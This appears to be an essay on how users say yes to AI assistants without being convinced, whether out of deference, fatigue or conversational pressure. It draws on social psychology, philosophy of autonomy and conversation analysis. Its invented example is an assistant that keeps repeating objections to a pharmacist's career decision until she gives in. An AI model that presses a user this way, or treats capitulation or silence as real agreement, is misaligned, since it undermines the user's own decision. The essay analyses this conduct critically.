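# Acquiescence from Fatigue, Deference and Conversational Pressure in Human-AI Dialogue

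## What it means to say yes without agreeing

Acquiescence is saying yes, or ceasing to object, without being convinced. People do it with colleagues, doctors and salespeople, and also with AI assistants. An assistant often has little besides the user's words to go by, so when someone types "yes", it may draft a letter or drop a warning even if the person privately disagrees. Social psychologists have studied this kind of yielding since the 1950s, mostly between people, while experiments with chatbots are much more recent. In one philosophical argument, a person's reply to counter-arguments shows how autonomously she chose, and a yes given only to be left alone would make that test unreliable.

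In an invented example, Ruth, a hospital pharmacist, tells an assistant that she is going to turn down a promotion to head of department because the job would take up her evenings. The assistant objects that the higher salary would clear her loan years sooner. Ruth replies that she has thought about the money. The assistant then objects that the head of department draws up the rota, so she would have more control over her evenings than she has now. Ruth writes that she still doesn't want the job. The assistant's third objection is that she would give up a good deal of money by refusing. Ruth writes, "OK, you're right."

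### Four stories behind the same words

Perhaps the point about the rota has persuaded Ruth. She was worried about her evenings, and now she is much less worried. She would tell her sister the same thing tomorrow and could explain why.

Or perhaps she never thought much about the rota. She assumes the assistant knows better, since it was trained on far more writing about careers than she will ever read. She now believes she should accept, and if her sister asks why, she will say that the assistant thought so.

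In the other two stories, she says yes without changing her mind, and she turns down the promotion in the morning. In one, she finds it awkward to keep saying no to an assistant so patient and polite. In the other, it is past eleven, she has an early shift, and a quick yes will let her shut the laptop.

Only the Ruth who accepted the point about the rota genuinely agrees, which means she holds the view because of the reasons for it, in private as well as aloud. The Ruth who trusts the assistant defers to it, adopting a view because of who holds it. The awkward Ruth and the tired Ruth both acquiesce. They also capitulate, which means they acquiesce after resisting because it is harder to keep resisting than to give in. If Ruth had typed "you're right" after the first objection, out of politeness, she would have acquiesced without capitulating.

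In the last two cases, Ruth has different reasons not to disagree. She wants to sleep when she is tired, but when she feels awkward she is under conversational pressure, meaning that the norms and expectations of talking with someone make it harder to disagree.

Whether Ruth believes the conclusion and why she believes it are separate questions. Asking only whether she meant her yes distinguishes outward compliance (going along in what one says or does) from private acceptance (coming to believe it). But it groups the Ruth who deferred with the Ruth who followed the argument, though only the second could defend the decision. Counting a yes as genuine only if she said it for her own reasons wrongly groups the deferring Ruth with the tired one, though the deferring Ruth is sincere and is about to take the job.

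Neither is clear from her words. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) identified agreement using keyword lists, which for the human participants covered casual affirmations and direct validation. Such a list would presumably count all four Ruths as agreeing.

### When deference is reasonable

Genuine agreement, in the sense used here, rests on the things that would make the job suit Ruth, such as the rota or the money. When she defers, her reason is that the assistant knows better. That gives her a reason to believe the job would suit her, but it isn't one of the things that would make it suit her, so she doesn't genuinely agree. This isn't a criticism of deference. Most people defer to doctors and accountants, and would do worse if they stopped.

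How far deference should go is disputed. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes AI preemptionism, the view that when an AI system is a recognised authority in some field, its verdict should replace the user's own reasons. The argument for it is that if the system is right more often than the user, mixing in the user's own judgement only lowers accuracy. The view extends a thesis about human authorities that the philosopher Linda Zagzebski adopted from Joseph Raz. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) notes that this thesis has been criticised.

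Lange rejects the view that a user should replace her own reasons with an AI's verdict. The system may have missed something she knows, and if its answers never show hesitation, she has few signs of this. If the verdict is unexplained, replacing her reasons with it also leaves her with no grounds she can inspect. Lange instead proposes a "total evidence" view, in which she weighs the verdict alongside her own reasons. On this view, she should withhold or revisit deference when the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has reasons the system plausibly did not consider.

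Ruth's deference falls well short of that standard. She knows things about her department and her temperament that the assistant doesn't, and it is hard to see what track record it could have on how she should spend her evenings. If she had asked how the raise would affect her tax, deferring might have been sensible. *Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual Ethics* (2025) finds no real tension between inquiring autonomously and deferring to authorities for knowledge one cannot acquire oneself.

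There is some evidence on how readily people accept a machine's answer without being given reasons. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave 420 students reasoning questions, then returned to the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). This time, an AI assistant endorsed the wrong answer. Of the students who saw only a single line stating that this answer was correct, 17% switched to it. Of those who could discuss the question with the assistant for up to five minutes, 42% switched.

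The single line contained no argument, so deference is the most likely explanation for the 17%, although a few students may have had second thoughts. It would be a mistake to attribute the other 25 points to argument alone, because people in a conversation face conversational pressure as well as reasons.

An assistant's track record can justify such deference only if the user has some way of seeing it. In the same experiment, among students who saw only the bare line and learned the correct answer after each question, 25% followed an assistant that had been right on all four earlier questions, while 6% followed one that had been wrong on all four. Among students who saw only the bare line and did not learn the answers, the figures were 19% and 16%.

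Deference usually comes from perceived machine authority, which is a user's belief, correct or not, that an AI system knows better or is entitled to direct them. A user who thinks the system knows better will tend to believe it. But a user who thinks it has the right to decide, perhaps because her employer installed it to apply company policy, may acquiesce, doing as it says without believing any of it.

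### Kelman's three processes

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman began with a two-way contrast between public conformity and private acceptance, but gave it up. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) looks back on his doctoral research, in which seventh-grade pupils heard a message about comic books that went against their own views and then wrote essays. Some were strongly encouraged to support the message and promised a reward for doing so, while others had a much freer choice. Public conformity and private acceptance evidently had different causes, because the pupils under pressure conformed more in their essays, but the freer pupils showed more attitude change on a separate questionnaire.

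Then Kelman looked at religious conversion and "brainwashing", where the contrast failed. Those people really did believe what they said, yet their beliefs stayed dependent on support from outside. Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, therefore distinguished three processes:

- Compliance: a person accepts influence to win a favourable reaction or avoid an unfavourable one. The new behaviour tends to appear only when the other party can observe it.
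- Identification: a person accepts influence to establish or keep up a relationship that is part of how she sees herself. She believes what she says, but the belief shows mainly while that relationship is on her mind.
- Internalisation: a person accepts influence because it fits her own values. The result no longer depends on its source and shows whenever those values bear on the matter.

To test this, Kelman played Black first-year college students one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. The speaker seemed to control rewards and punishments, or seemed attractive, credible, or none of these. The students then filled out three questionnaires. The speaker could see their answers to the first. For the second, the speaker was on their minds but could not see their answers, and for the third, the speaker was neither watching nor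 on their minds. Students who had heard the powerful speaker showed a change in their answers only when the speaker could see them. With the attractive speaker, the change lasted as long as the speaker was on their minds, and with the credible speaker, it appeared on all three questionnaires.

### Informational and normative influence

Three years before Kelman's paper, the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two kinds of social influence by motive in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Informational influence leads a person to accept information from someone else as evidence about reality. Normative influence leads her to conform to another person's positive expectations, meaning those that bring good feeling when met and alienation when not. The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. People can say things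 they don't believe in order to fit in, and they can accept an opponent's word as evidence without wanting to agree.

Their experiment studied conformity, which means moving one's answer towards others' answers. It adapted psychologist Solomon Asch's procedure, in which students match the lengths of lines after hearing others give plainly wrong answers. Students who answered anonymously, by pressing a button, made an average of 5.92 errors in the direction of the false answers, against 7.08 for those who sat face to face with the others. When the experimenters told anonymous students that they formed a group competing for theatre tickets, the average rose to 12.47. Obligation to the group had roughly doubled the errors, although it gave students no better information about the lines.

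But students who answered anonymously still made more errors than people who judge alone, whose error count in Asch's work was below one. Deutsch and Gerard took this as a sign of informational influence, though some students had not understood that their answers were anonymous. They also found that students who started with the harder task, judging the lines from memory, made more errors over the whole session (5.71 versus 4.12). They suggested that a person who has given in once becomes easier to influence again.

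Deutsch and Gerard considered what happens when a measuring instrument you believe infallible contradicts your eyes about which of two lines is longer. You may well change your answer, but they thought this could hardly count as normative influence "except in the most indirect sense". Unlike a measuring instrument, however, an assistant can reply. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports mixed findings on whether machines exert either kind of influence. Normative pressure from them is generally weaker, though it can grow when a robot looks or behaves more like a person. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) asked people who had discussed social issues with AI agents whether they had felt any pressure to agree. Of those who talked with a single agent, 3% (one person) said they had, compared with 20% of those who talked with five. So people like the awkward Ruth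 may be fairly rare, unless those who yield out of awkwardness don't notice or admit it.

Neither of these older schemes fits the four stories neatly.

| Why Ruth wrote "OK, you're right" | Term used here | Kelman | Deutsch and Gerard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The point about the rota convinced her | Genuine agreement | Internalisation | Informational |
| She assumed that the assistant knows better | Deference | Internalisation by its cause, but not by its effects | Informational |
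| Another no felt awkward | Capitulation | Compliance | Normative |
| She was tired and wanted to stop | Capitulation | Compliance, at a stretch | Neither |

Deference is hard to place in Kelman's scheme, because he names credibility, meaning expertness and trustworthiness, as the source of power behind internalisation. The Ruth who defers would therefore count as having internalised her view, as would the Ruth who followed the argument. But an internalised view should be able to survive without its source, and the deferring Ruth's can't. If she learns that the assistant gives poor career advice, she will drop the belief, whereas the other Ruth will keep hers as long as the head of department really does draw up the rota. Deutsch and Gerard's distinction doesn't separate the two either, because a fact about the rota and a verdict given without reasons are both information from someone else.

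Fatigue fits even less well. The tired Ruth has learned nothing and isn't trying to please the assistant. She wants the conversation to end. One could call this compliance because the assistant controls when the objections stop, but its approval has little to do with why she says yes.

None of the four stories is a case of identification. Ruth's would be if she had talked to the assistant every night for a year and had come to see herself as its pupil. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that people who had talked with a chatbot that reinforced their opinions attended more to friendliness and warmth. That falls short of a relationship that defines who someone is, but it suggests where such a relationship might begin.

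### What it costs to hold out

After the third objection, Ruth can keep arguing, leave without agreeing, or give in. If she leaves, she may lose, or expect to lose, almost nothing, since she can close the window. But the loss may be considerable if the assistant is halfway through a job she needs tonight, or if she thinks it will raise the matter again tomorrow.

An unconvinced person who weighs only the drawbacks of each option will give in when that has fewer drawbacks than either arguing on or leaving the conversation. Ruth is tired and loses very little by typing "you're right", because it commits her to nothing and she can still refuse the hospital job in the morning. If the assistant were about to send the hospital her acceptance, she would have much more to lose by giving in, and would probably find the energy to say no again. A yes that commits the person to nothing is therefore weak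 evidence of what they think.

The assistant's third objection was a bare repetition, a further challenge that brings no new reason or evidence. It only restated the point about money. If the assistant had worked out that the raise would clear the loan four years early, that would have been new evidence. The term describes what the challenger contributes, so the listener may still change her mind for good reasons afterwards. Perhaps the third message just gave Ruth time to absorb the point about the rota. But a bare repetition always adds something to *R*, even if it is only the effort of reading it and answering again.

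### Hard cases

Suppose Ruth had written, "OK, say you're right. What would I tell my team?" She is accepting the claim only for the sake of argument, so she hasn't acquiesced. Read literally, the definition would include her reply, because she says yes without being convinced. It needs to cover only a yes that passes for the speaker's own view. The assistant would misread her if it forgot that she was only supposing and, ten messages later, treated the matter as settled.

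People also drop disagreements because they aren't worth the time. Suppose an assistant keeps suggesting a different subject line for Ruth's email, and she says no twice and then writes "fine". This is capitulation by the definition, but the term describes why she yielded and doesn't imply weakness or bad judgement. If she had written "let's leave it, I'm keeping mine", she would have stopped arguing but still objected, so she wouldn't have acquiesced.

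The case of someone who is persuaded while tired is harder to classify. Suppose it is past eleven and Ruth is exhausted, but she does see the point about the rota. She genuinely agrees, because the point persuades her and she only happens to be tired. One way to check is to ask what she would have written if the assistant had never mentioned the rota. If she would have typed the same three words anyway to get to bed, then the reason and the fatigue were each enough to produce her reply, and it doesn't fit neatly as either agreement or acquiescence.

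Tiredness can also impair judgement itself. A bad argument that Ruth would have seen through at noon might persuade her at midnight. She would then genuinely agree, because she would believe the conclusion for the reasons she sees. Tiredness would have weakened her reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and let them change what one believes or does. She may wonder the next morning what she was thinking, but that wouldn't show that she gave in without agreeing.

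## Why a user's answer to a counter-argument might show autonomy

Before it drafts Ruth's letter turning down the promotion, an assistant might look for some sign that the decision is really hers. It could run a challenge test, which means offering her counter-reasons and taking her response as evidence of how autonomously she chose. A person chooses autonomously, roughly, when she governs the choice herself and acts on motives and values that are her own. The argument for the test has three premises:

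1. A person who chooses autonomously can recognise and respond to reasons that bear on the choice.
2. Counter-reasons offered in conversation give that capacity an occasion to show.
3. The reply reveals whether the person exercised it.

If all three premises hold, an observer can judge from the reply how autonomously the person chose. One advantage is that the observer needn't approve of the choice. Ruth can turn down a lot of money and still be judged autonomous, provided she addresses the reasons for taking it. The first two premises draw on decades of philosophical work, nearly all of it about people answering other people, while the third has much less work behind it.

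### What responding to reasons involves

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a detailed account of reasons-responsiveness, in which a person is morally responsible for an action only if it comes from a "mechanism" that is the person's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains that "mechanism" means little more than the way the action came about, such as ordinary practical reasoning as opposed to hypnosis.

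Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate Fischer and Ravizza's account with a concert ticket. Suppose you pay $50 to hear the Los Angeles Philharmonic. You are receptive to reasons if, thinking in the same way, you would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy. Fischer and Ravizza also require the cases in which you would recognise a reason to form an understandable pattern, because your thinking would be very strange if you saw $5 million as too expensive but had no problem with $6 million.

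Reactivity is the capacity to turn the reasons you recognise into choices and then into action. Fischer and Ravizza require much less of it than of receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons. They require only one possible case in which you see a sufficient reason to do otherwise and do otherwise because of it. They think a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to all of them, but many commentators dispute this.

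Ruth would be receptive if she could see that control over the rota counts in favour of the job. She would be reactive if she would take the job were the case for it strong enough, for example if it left every evening free. She could be both and still turn the job down as it stands.

The mechanism must also be the person's own, because a hypnotist or a brainwasher could leave someone with reasoning that responds well to reasons. Such a person might answer every objection sensibly, so a challenge test might not detect that the reasoning isn't her own.

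This is a theory of responsibility, so the first premise needs a further step to reach autonomy. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* supplies that step by arguing that autonomy itself depends on responsiveness to reasons. Other accounts define autonomy differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Harry Frankfurt counts a preference as autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it, and someone could do that without being able to weigh anything against it. Sarah Buss treats people as self-governing unless an affliction such as pain, depression or fatigue badly distorts their reasoning. On Buss's account, an assistant might learn more about Ruth's autonomy by asking how she had slept than by giving her a counter-argument about salaries.

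### Whether the reasons have to be good ones

According to Fischer and Ravizza's summary in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason* (1992), Susan Wolf holds that the freedom responsibility requires is the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. This is more than a capacity to respond to reasons of some kind. Philosophers call this sort of ability normative competence.

Wolf's best-known example is JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up admiring his father and wanting to be just like him. JoJo endorses his own desires as fully as anyone could. Wolf still denies that he is free or responsible, because his upbringing destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong. If someone objected to his cruelty, he might answer fluently, drawing entirely on his father's values.

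Natalie Stoljar applies the idea to people who have absorbed norms that oppress them. Lee (2022), in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*, describes Stoljar's version as requiring true beliefs as well as critical reflection. A much-discussed example is an eighteen-year-old college student who does well, has many friends, and still feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair and make-up. She may have thought carefully about this, but if she did so while falsely believing that her worth depends on her appearance, she does not meet Stoljar's standard.

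If Wolf or Stoljar is right, an observer can't grade a reply without first deciding which reasons are good and which norms are false. The test then loses much of its appeal, because the observer has to take a side. For example, an assistant that thought ambition obviously good would give Ruth a lower grade for putting too little weight on it. This doesn't refute the two views, and JoJo is a hard case for anyone who rejects them. But a challenge test that stays neutral about how people should live needs a different account of autonomy.

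### The Deferential Wife

Andrea Westlund argues that autonomy requires a disposition to hold oneself answerable to outside critical perspectives on the commitments that guide one's actions, whatever those commitments are. She developed this view partly in response to the Deferential Wife, a character Thomas Hill introduced in 1973. The Deferential Wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and willingly moves to a new city for his career. She doesn't do this in exchange for his giving way on other matters. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his.

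Hill's diagnosis was moral, that the wife fails to respect herself as her husband's equal. Westlund looks instead at how she responds when someone asks her to explain herself. Jackson (2018), in *Phenomenology of Autonomy in Westlund and Wheelis*, quotes an exchange Westlund imagined, in which a friend asks the wife why she has agreed to move to Minneapolis. The wife replies that it is a great opportunity for him, that he has surely thought it through, and finally that she just wants him to have what he wants. All her reasons lead back to her husband. Westlund calls this deep deference, meaning that the wife's only basis for deferring is itself deferential.

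Westlund then imagines an extreme Anti-Feminist, who also believes that wives should let their husbands decide. Her life may look much the same from outside. But when someone questions her, she has a justification ready, perhaps from her religious creed, and she will keep discussing it. Westlund counts her as autonomous even if the justification is bad.

The two women may not differ much. If the Anti-Feminist defers to her husband because the Bible tells her to, she may have handed her judgement to a different authority and merely be better at explaining it. Westlund answers that the Anti-Feminist remains willing to enter an open-ended discussion in which she examines her own commitments.

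In Westlund (2011), *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, deference is deep when a person hears every challenge as though it were addressed through her to someone else. She may be able to construct arguments and examine objections, but she has no sense that an answer is hers to give. So a person who defers still answers for herself if she takes questions about her deference as questions for her. Westlund doesn't require her to win the argument, only to be open to finding that she can't defend her commitment.

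The Ruth who defers to the assistant probably meets this condition. If her sister asks why she trusts its career advice, she can point to its training. That may be a weak reason, but it is her own and her sister can argue with it. She would be deeply deferential if she could say only that the assistant had told her to trust it.

Westlund's example is difficult to apply to an assistant because the person who questions the wife is a friend. If her husband had raised the objections to Minneapolis, she might have dropped the move as readily as she had accepted it, and he might have thought her unusually open to reason. An assistant that challenges a user who already defers to it is in the husband's position. Testing whether the user's deference is deep would require a challenge from someone else, or at least one about her reasons for trusting the assistant.

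### The case for asking

The second premise is that a conversation gives a person a chance to show this capacity. Lee (2022) makes a similar argument in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*. Lee asks how one person should decide whether another is autonomous, especially when the two disagree about it. Jane, an invented character, is happy as a traditional housewife. By Stoljar's standard she lacks autonomy, because she doesn't critically exclude oppressive norms about women. Jane would detest this verdict and says her life is what she really wants.

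Lee thinks it would be wrong to call someone non-autonomous without consulting her. It is disrespectful to overrule someone's account of her own life without hearing it, and careless, since an outsider can easily be mistaken about what she wants and why. The judgment also has practical consequences. Doctors, for example, defer to the decisions, even imprudent ones, of patients they regard as autonomous. So Lee puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to deny that a person is autonomous.

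Asking people why they hold a view can considerably change how autonomous they appear. Lee discusses women who oppose abortion and accept traditional roles, and who an outsider might think had accepted sexist norms uncritically. In Faye Ginsburg's research, such women often described early ambivalence about pregnancy, or even resistance to it. Some had first identified with liberal feminism and reached their present view by criticising that commitment. This is evidence that they had responded to reasons, whether or not one agrees with their view.

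Nobody had to argue with these women to learn this. Lee mostly recommends asking people for their reasons and listening to the answers, which is milder than offering counter-reasons. A counter-argument does add something, because a person can't rehearse a reply to a point she has never heard, the way she can rehearse an account of her life. Still, an assistant could begin by asking Ruth how she had decided. She might say that she had drawn up the rota for six months while covering for a colleague, and had hated it.

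Stoljar raises a problem that supports the second premise. In Benson, Christman and colleagues (2011), *Commentaries on Catriona Mackenzie and Jacqui Poltera*, she points out that a disposition to answer challenges shows only when challenges come, and that people living under an oppressive ideology may meet very few. Westlund replies that a person who would answer still differs from one who wouldn't, even if nobody asks. Most people have some deeply held values that no one has questioned, and those values are no less their own. If Westlund is right, a challenge can reveal autonomy but doesn't create it, so the absence of a challenge doesn't show that a user lacks autonomy.

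Lee concedes two limits, one of which is that dialogue favours articulate people. Lee takes an example from the clinical ethicist Ingra Schellenberg, in which a patient called Betty refused a skin graft that might have saved her life. Betty seemed to think it unreasonable for her doctors to demand reasons at all. Westlund judged that she wasn't governing herself in this decision because she was in the grip of independence and opposition to authority. But Betty had long preferred solitude, and Schellenberg warned that socially vulnerable people may be especially likely to find it threatening to have to justify themselves in dialogue. Lee would not insist on dialogue in such a case. In a typed conversation, the same worry would apply to anyone who writes slowly or is using a second language.

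The other limit is that a person's skill at defending a choice can hide the influence of oppression on it. The college student might defend her beauty routine very well because she has absorbed the norms behind it. *Answerability*, a chapter on Westlund's approach, goes further and argues that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but isn't enough for autonomy.

Lee thinks neither limit outweighs the value of asking. That seems right for Lee's purpose, which is to stop outsiders from dismissing people without hearing them. But a challenge test can also be used to identify people who are *not* choosing autonomously, and the two limits are more serious problems for that use. Lee requires very good evidence to deny that someone is autonomous, and a clumsy reply or no reply would fall well short of that standard.

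### Whether a user owes an assistant an answer

Ruth might reasonably tell the assistant that her career is none of its business. Westlund doesn't think people owe an answer to everyone who demands one. As Lee explains, a legitimate challenge must meet two conditions. First, the critic's relationship to the person must make clear why her choice matters to the critic, and it must matter in a way that the critic can reasonably expect her to care about. Second, the kinds of response the challenge invites and tolerates must suit the context. She may respond by going away to think, or by showing that she is ending a relationship or practice that has come into question.

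Ruth's sister easily meets the first condition. An assistant may not, because it is doubtful that Ruth's choice matters to it at all. If Ruth asked an assistant at the hospital to override a dosage warning, however, it could fairly ask why, because the answer would matter to the patient and the hospital, and she would owe them an explanation. The assistant has no comparable reason to ask about her evenings.

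In the commentaries, John Christman suggests a way around this problem. If the purpose of answerability is to make sure that people have thought their commitments through, they could get the same benefit by "answering to a machine" programmed to ask the right questions. On that reading, Ruth might owe the assistant nothing and still gain from replying, as she might from a good questionnaire.

Westlund rejects the view that answerability is only a matter of sorting through reasons competently. On her account, an answerable person feels outside pressure to respond and also holds herself to responding, at least when the demand is legitimate. Paul Benson objects that this builds a contestable standard into autonomy, since people disagree about when anyone owes an answer. Westlund replies that the standard is itself open to argument. If people object to the idea that they ever owe a response,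 what matters is whether they would answer for their commitment to that position.

Christman and Westlund may both be right, since they describe different things. A machine can give Ruth an occasion to think, which is all the second premise strictly needs. But if she doesn't owe the machine an answer, we can learn almost nothing about her from her refusal to give one. A person who governs her own life may decline to discuss it with software, and so may a person who can't bear to examine her life. Ruth might even close the laptop to reflect in private.

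### Why the same reply can mean opposite things

If Ruth does answer, she might yield or hold firm whether or not she exercised the capacity. Yet according to the third premise, her reply is evidence of whether she did.

| | She weighed the point about the rota | She did not weigh it |
|---|---|---|
| She yields | It answers her worry about her evenings | She defers, feels awkward, or wants to go to bed |
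| She holds firm | She sees the point but still prefers her present work | She had made up her mind and only skimmed the message |

An observer who treats a change of mind as a sign of responsiveness will credit Ruth if she gives in because she is tired, and mark her down if she thinks hard about the counter-argument and keeps her view. Treating firmness as a sign of strong conviction is also unreliable, because Ruth might keep her view after only skimming the counter-argument.

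Asking a user to explain her answer helps only a little, as a case in James Rocha's commentary shows. Clayton Bigsby, from a sketch by the comedian Dave Chappelle, is a blind white supremacist who doesn't know that he is Black. He has written many books defending his views, so Rocha thinks Westlund would have to call him autonomous. Westlund replies that Bigsby is in the grip of his values, because he can't entertain the possibility that they are mistaken. On Westlund's account, even someone who rebuts every objection may not be answerable. Bigsby lacks a kind of humility, and it isn't obvious what a user could write in a chat to prove that she has it.

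A further problem is that, on Fischer and Ravizza's account, receptivity is a pattern across many possible situations, and a reply samples only one of them. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who recognises everyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. Asking him about anyone else would not reveal the gap. Conversely, Ruth might miss the point about the rota but be receptive to nearly everything else that bears on her career.

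The reply may also come from a different mechanism than the decision did. If Ruth decided on a quiet Sunday and the assistant challenges her after eleven on a weeknight, her answer shows how she reasons when exhausted. Saying "you're right" also can't show her reactivity, which is a matter of what she goes on to choose and do, so someone would have to see whether she takes the job.

A user's reply can still be evidence that they weighed the reason they were given. How strong that evidence is depends on how often people would give the same reply without weighing the reason. Imagine 100 users who think through the point about the rota, of whom 40 say yes, and another 100 who don't take it in. If 10 of the second group also say yes, then 40 of the 50 yeses come from people who weighed the point, so a yes is good evidence that the user did. If 40 of the second group say yes, a yes is no evidence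 either way. If 70 do, a yes suggests that the user probably didn't weigh the point, and holding firm becomes the better sign that they did, since 60 of the 90 users who hold firm had thought about it.

Philosophical argument can't show which of these invented cases is closest to the truth. The figure is unlikely to be zero, since some students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues switched to a wrong answer after reading a single bare line. It may also change during a conversation, if a user who has refused twice finds it harder to refuse a third time. The argument for the challenge test therefore depends on evidence about how often and why people yield to an assistant without being persuaded.

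## Pressure that comes from conversation itself

People in conversation follow rules that make agreeing easier than disagreeing, and Ruth has followed them all her life. They can make it harder for her to refuse the assistant's suggestion even though nobody has threatened her. The assistant can't demote her or tell her colleagues that she is stubborn, and it will still write her letter if she says no a third time. Philosophers have tried to work out what these rules are, and psychologists have measured how much people will put up with rather than break them.

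### What a speaker can expect

*Conversational pressure* (Goldberg, 2020) argues that people place obligations on one another just by talking. Goldberg thinks you have some duty to pay attention to anyone who addresses you, even a newspaper seller calling out in the street. If the speaker goes on to assert something, you owe her a fair hearing, since she has presented herself as someone who knows. You shouldn't dismiss her without considering whether she is trustworthy, though you don't have to presume that she is. If you reject what she asserted, you should normally tell her so.

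Other considerations can outweigh each of these duties, and not everyone accepts them. Anderson (2022), in *On What We Owe in Attention*, challenges the idea that a speaker can oblige someone to listen merely by addressing her.

Goldberg bases a claim about silence on the duty to voice disagreement. *Conversational silence, reconsidered* (Klieber, 2024) reconstructs his argument in detail. The philosopher Paul Grice understood conversation as a cooperative activity in which people contribute what its shared purpose requires. Someone who silently rejects a claim isn't cooperating, because the others may come away with a false idea of what she thinks, and perhaps of whether the claim is true. Every competent speaker knows this, so a speaker may assume by default that a silent listener has not rejected what she heard. Goldberg also treats silence as acceptance and, where people are carefully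 exchanging reliable information, even as belief.

Goldberg also offers evidence that people read silence this way. Ten languages have a proverb meaning that silence is consent, and some organisations adopt a proposal if nobody objects. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert's research suggests that people accept what they hear unless they make an effort to reject it.

If Goldberg is right, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing even when no threat is involved, because a listener who agrees needs to do nothing, while one who disagrees has to speak up and usually explain why.

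The default doesn't apply when the exchange isn't really a cooperative conversation, as when a stranger on a train won't stop talking. It also doesn't apply when the listener has a stronger reason to keep quiet, for example because objecting would be dangerous or the matter is too trivial.

### What else silence can mean

Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, thinks the exceptions are too common to count as exceptions. People save their objections for when they will matter, like a parent who doesn't want a teenager to tune her out. They may lack the standing to object, as prisoners do with guards. Some are shy or come from a culture that discourages open disagreement, and even within one culture silence can express either assent or dissent. People are also often tired or busy. Lackey finds this last reason perhaps the most damaging to Goldberg's view because others can seldom detect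 it; she hardly knows when members of her own family are preoccupied.

Klieber objects that silence can express disagreement even when none of Goldberg's exceptions applies. In one of her examples, a couple have been fighting, and Remi says that they will get through it because they love each other. Maggie looks at him and says nothing. She could easily have spoken, and the matter isn't trivial, yet Remi understands that she doesn't agree. Her silence is also cooperative, since he learns what he needs to know from it. Klieber concludes that we have to interpret silences case by case, much as we work out what a speaker is hinting at. Alessandra Tanesini had already argued in *Eloquent Silences* that some silences are acts of communication.

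Tanesini's *Speech in non-ideal conditions* (2023) adds that Goldberg's account neglects differences in power. She argues that a rule against silent rejection holds only for a time, when speakers bring it into force through assertions that also set what others may do. Goldberg had tried to answer the worry about power in the chapter *Silence Misinterpreted*, which argues that the default helps explain how oppression works. Powerful people wrongly assume that the default applies, and so mistake the silence of people who dare not object for acceptance. Goldberg also thinks the default is part of the remedy. Tanesini rejects both claims.

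Lackey, Klieber and Tanesini give good reasons not to infer much from silence, but the pressure largely remains. If Ruth expects others to take her silence as agreement, she has a reason to speak up whether or not they would be entitled to take it that way.

In a typed chat, a user is more likely to skip a point than to say nothing. Suppose Ruth had ignored the remark about the rota and written, "Please draft the letter." Klieber distinguishes skipping a point from literal silence and doubts that one principle could cover both. Inferring agreement from silence is already doubtful, and an assistant that treated the rota as settled because Ruth hadn't disputed it would have even weaker grounds.

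### How people say no

Researchers in conversation analysis, who study recordings of everyday talk, have long reported that people agree quickly and plainly but delay and soften disagreement. Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, illustrate this with two invitations from a single telephone call. When Rose asks Bea to come and see her sometime, Bea accepts before Rose has finished. Later in the call, Rose invites her for coffee that morning. Bea calls the offer sweet, says she doesn't think she can make it, and explains that she has an advertisement in the paper and has to stay near the phone.

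Analysts call the acceptance "preferred" and the refusal "dispreferred". The terms describe social norms, so Bea's refusal would be dispreferred even if she couldn't stand Rose's coffee.

People tend to say yes faster than no, but the difference is less regular than people used to think. In an earlier study of 219 yes-or-no questions, which Kendrick and Torreira cite, "yes" came after about 75 milliseconds on average and "no" after about 400. Kendrick and Torreira measured 195 replies to invitations, requests and similar proposals, and found that the most common gaps were about the same for acceptances and refusals. Refusals became more likely than acceptances only after a silence of about 700 milliseconds. After a gap of more than 300 milliseconds, a plain yes was less likely and some kind of qualification was more likely, whether people accepted or refused.

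Speakers often help each other avoid open disagreement. In one recorded exchange, someone asks whether a place has a good cook. After 1.7 seconds of silence, the same person asks, "Nothing special?", which lets the other person agree by answering "No." Ruth's assistant does the opposite by giving her another objection to answer each time she hesitates or refuses.

These norms can change once an argument has started. Kotthoff, who studied disputes in German and English, found that after people have openly disagreed, they expect each other to defend their positions, and they concede reluctantly. Stokoe, Huma and colleagues (2019) examined delayed agreement in conversations that included sales calls and police negotiations with people in crisis. Some people who had resisted eventually agreed, but slowly.

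By her third refusal, Ruth is in a dispute, where continuing to disagree is normal, so the norms of conversation don't by themselves explain why that refusal would be harder than the first. If she still finds it harder each time, the cause is more likely to be tiredness, or a wish not to seem difficult, than a general rule in favour of agreement.

### Handing over an unlocked phone

This kind of pressure is easy to underestimate. In two studies reported in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (Sommers and Bohns, 2019), a researcher asked 209 laboratory participants to unlock their phones and hand them over to be searched while they waited in another room. Another 194 people only imagined the request and judged whether a reasonable person would agree to it.

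In the first study, 100 of the 103 people who faced the request handed over their phones. Most of those who only imagined it thought a reasonable person would refuse. Criminal Legal News reports that 86% predicted refusal in one study and 88% in the other, while actual compliance was 97% and 90%. People who faced the request also felt less free to refuse than those who imagined it had expected.

In the second study, the researcher told people that they could refuse, but this didn't significantly reduce compliance or make them feel freer. Sommers and Bohns conclude that the pressure is "social, not informational", meaning that people know they may say no but find it hard to say it to someone's face.

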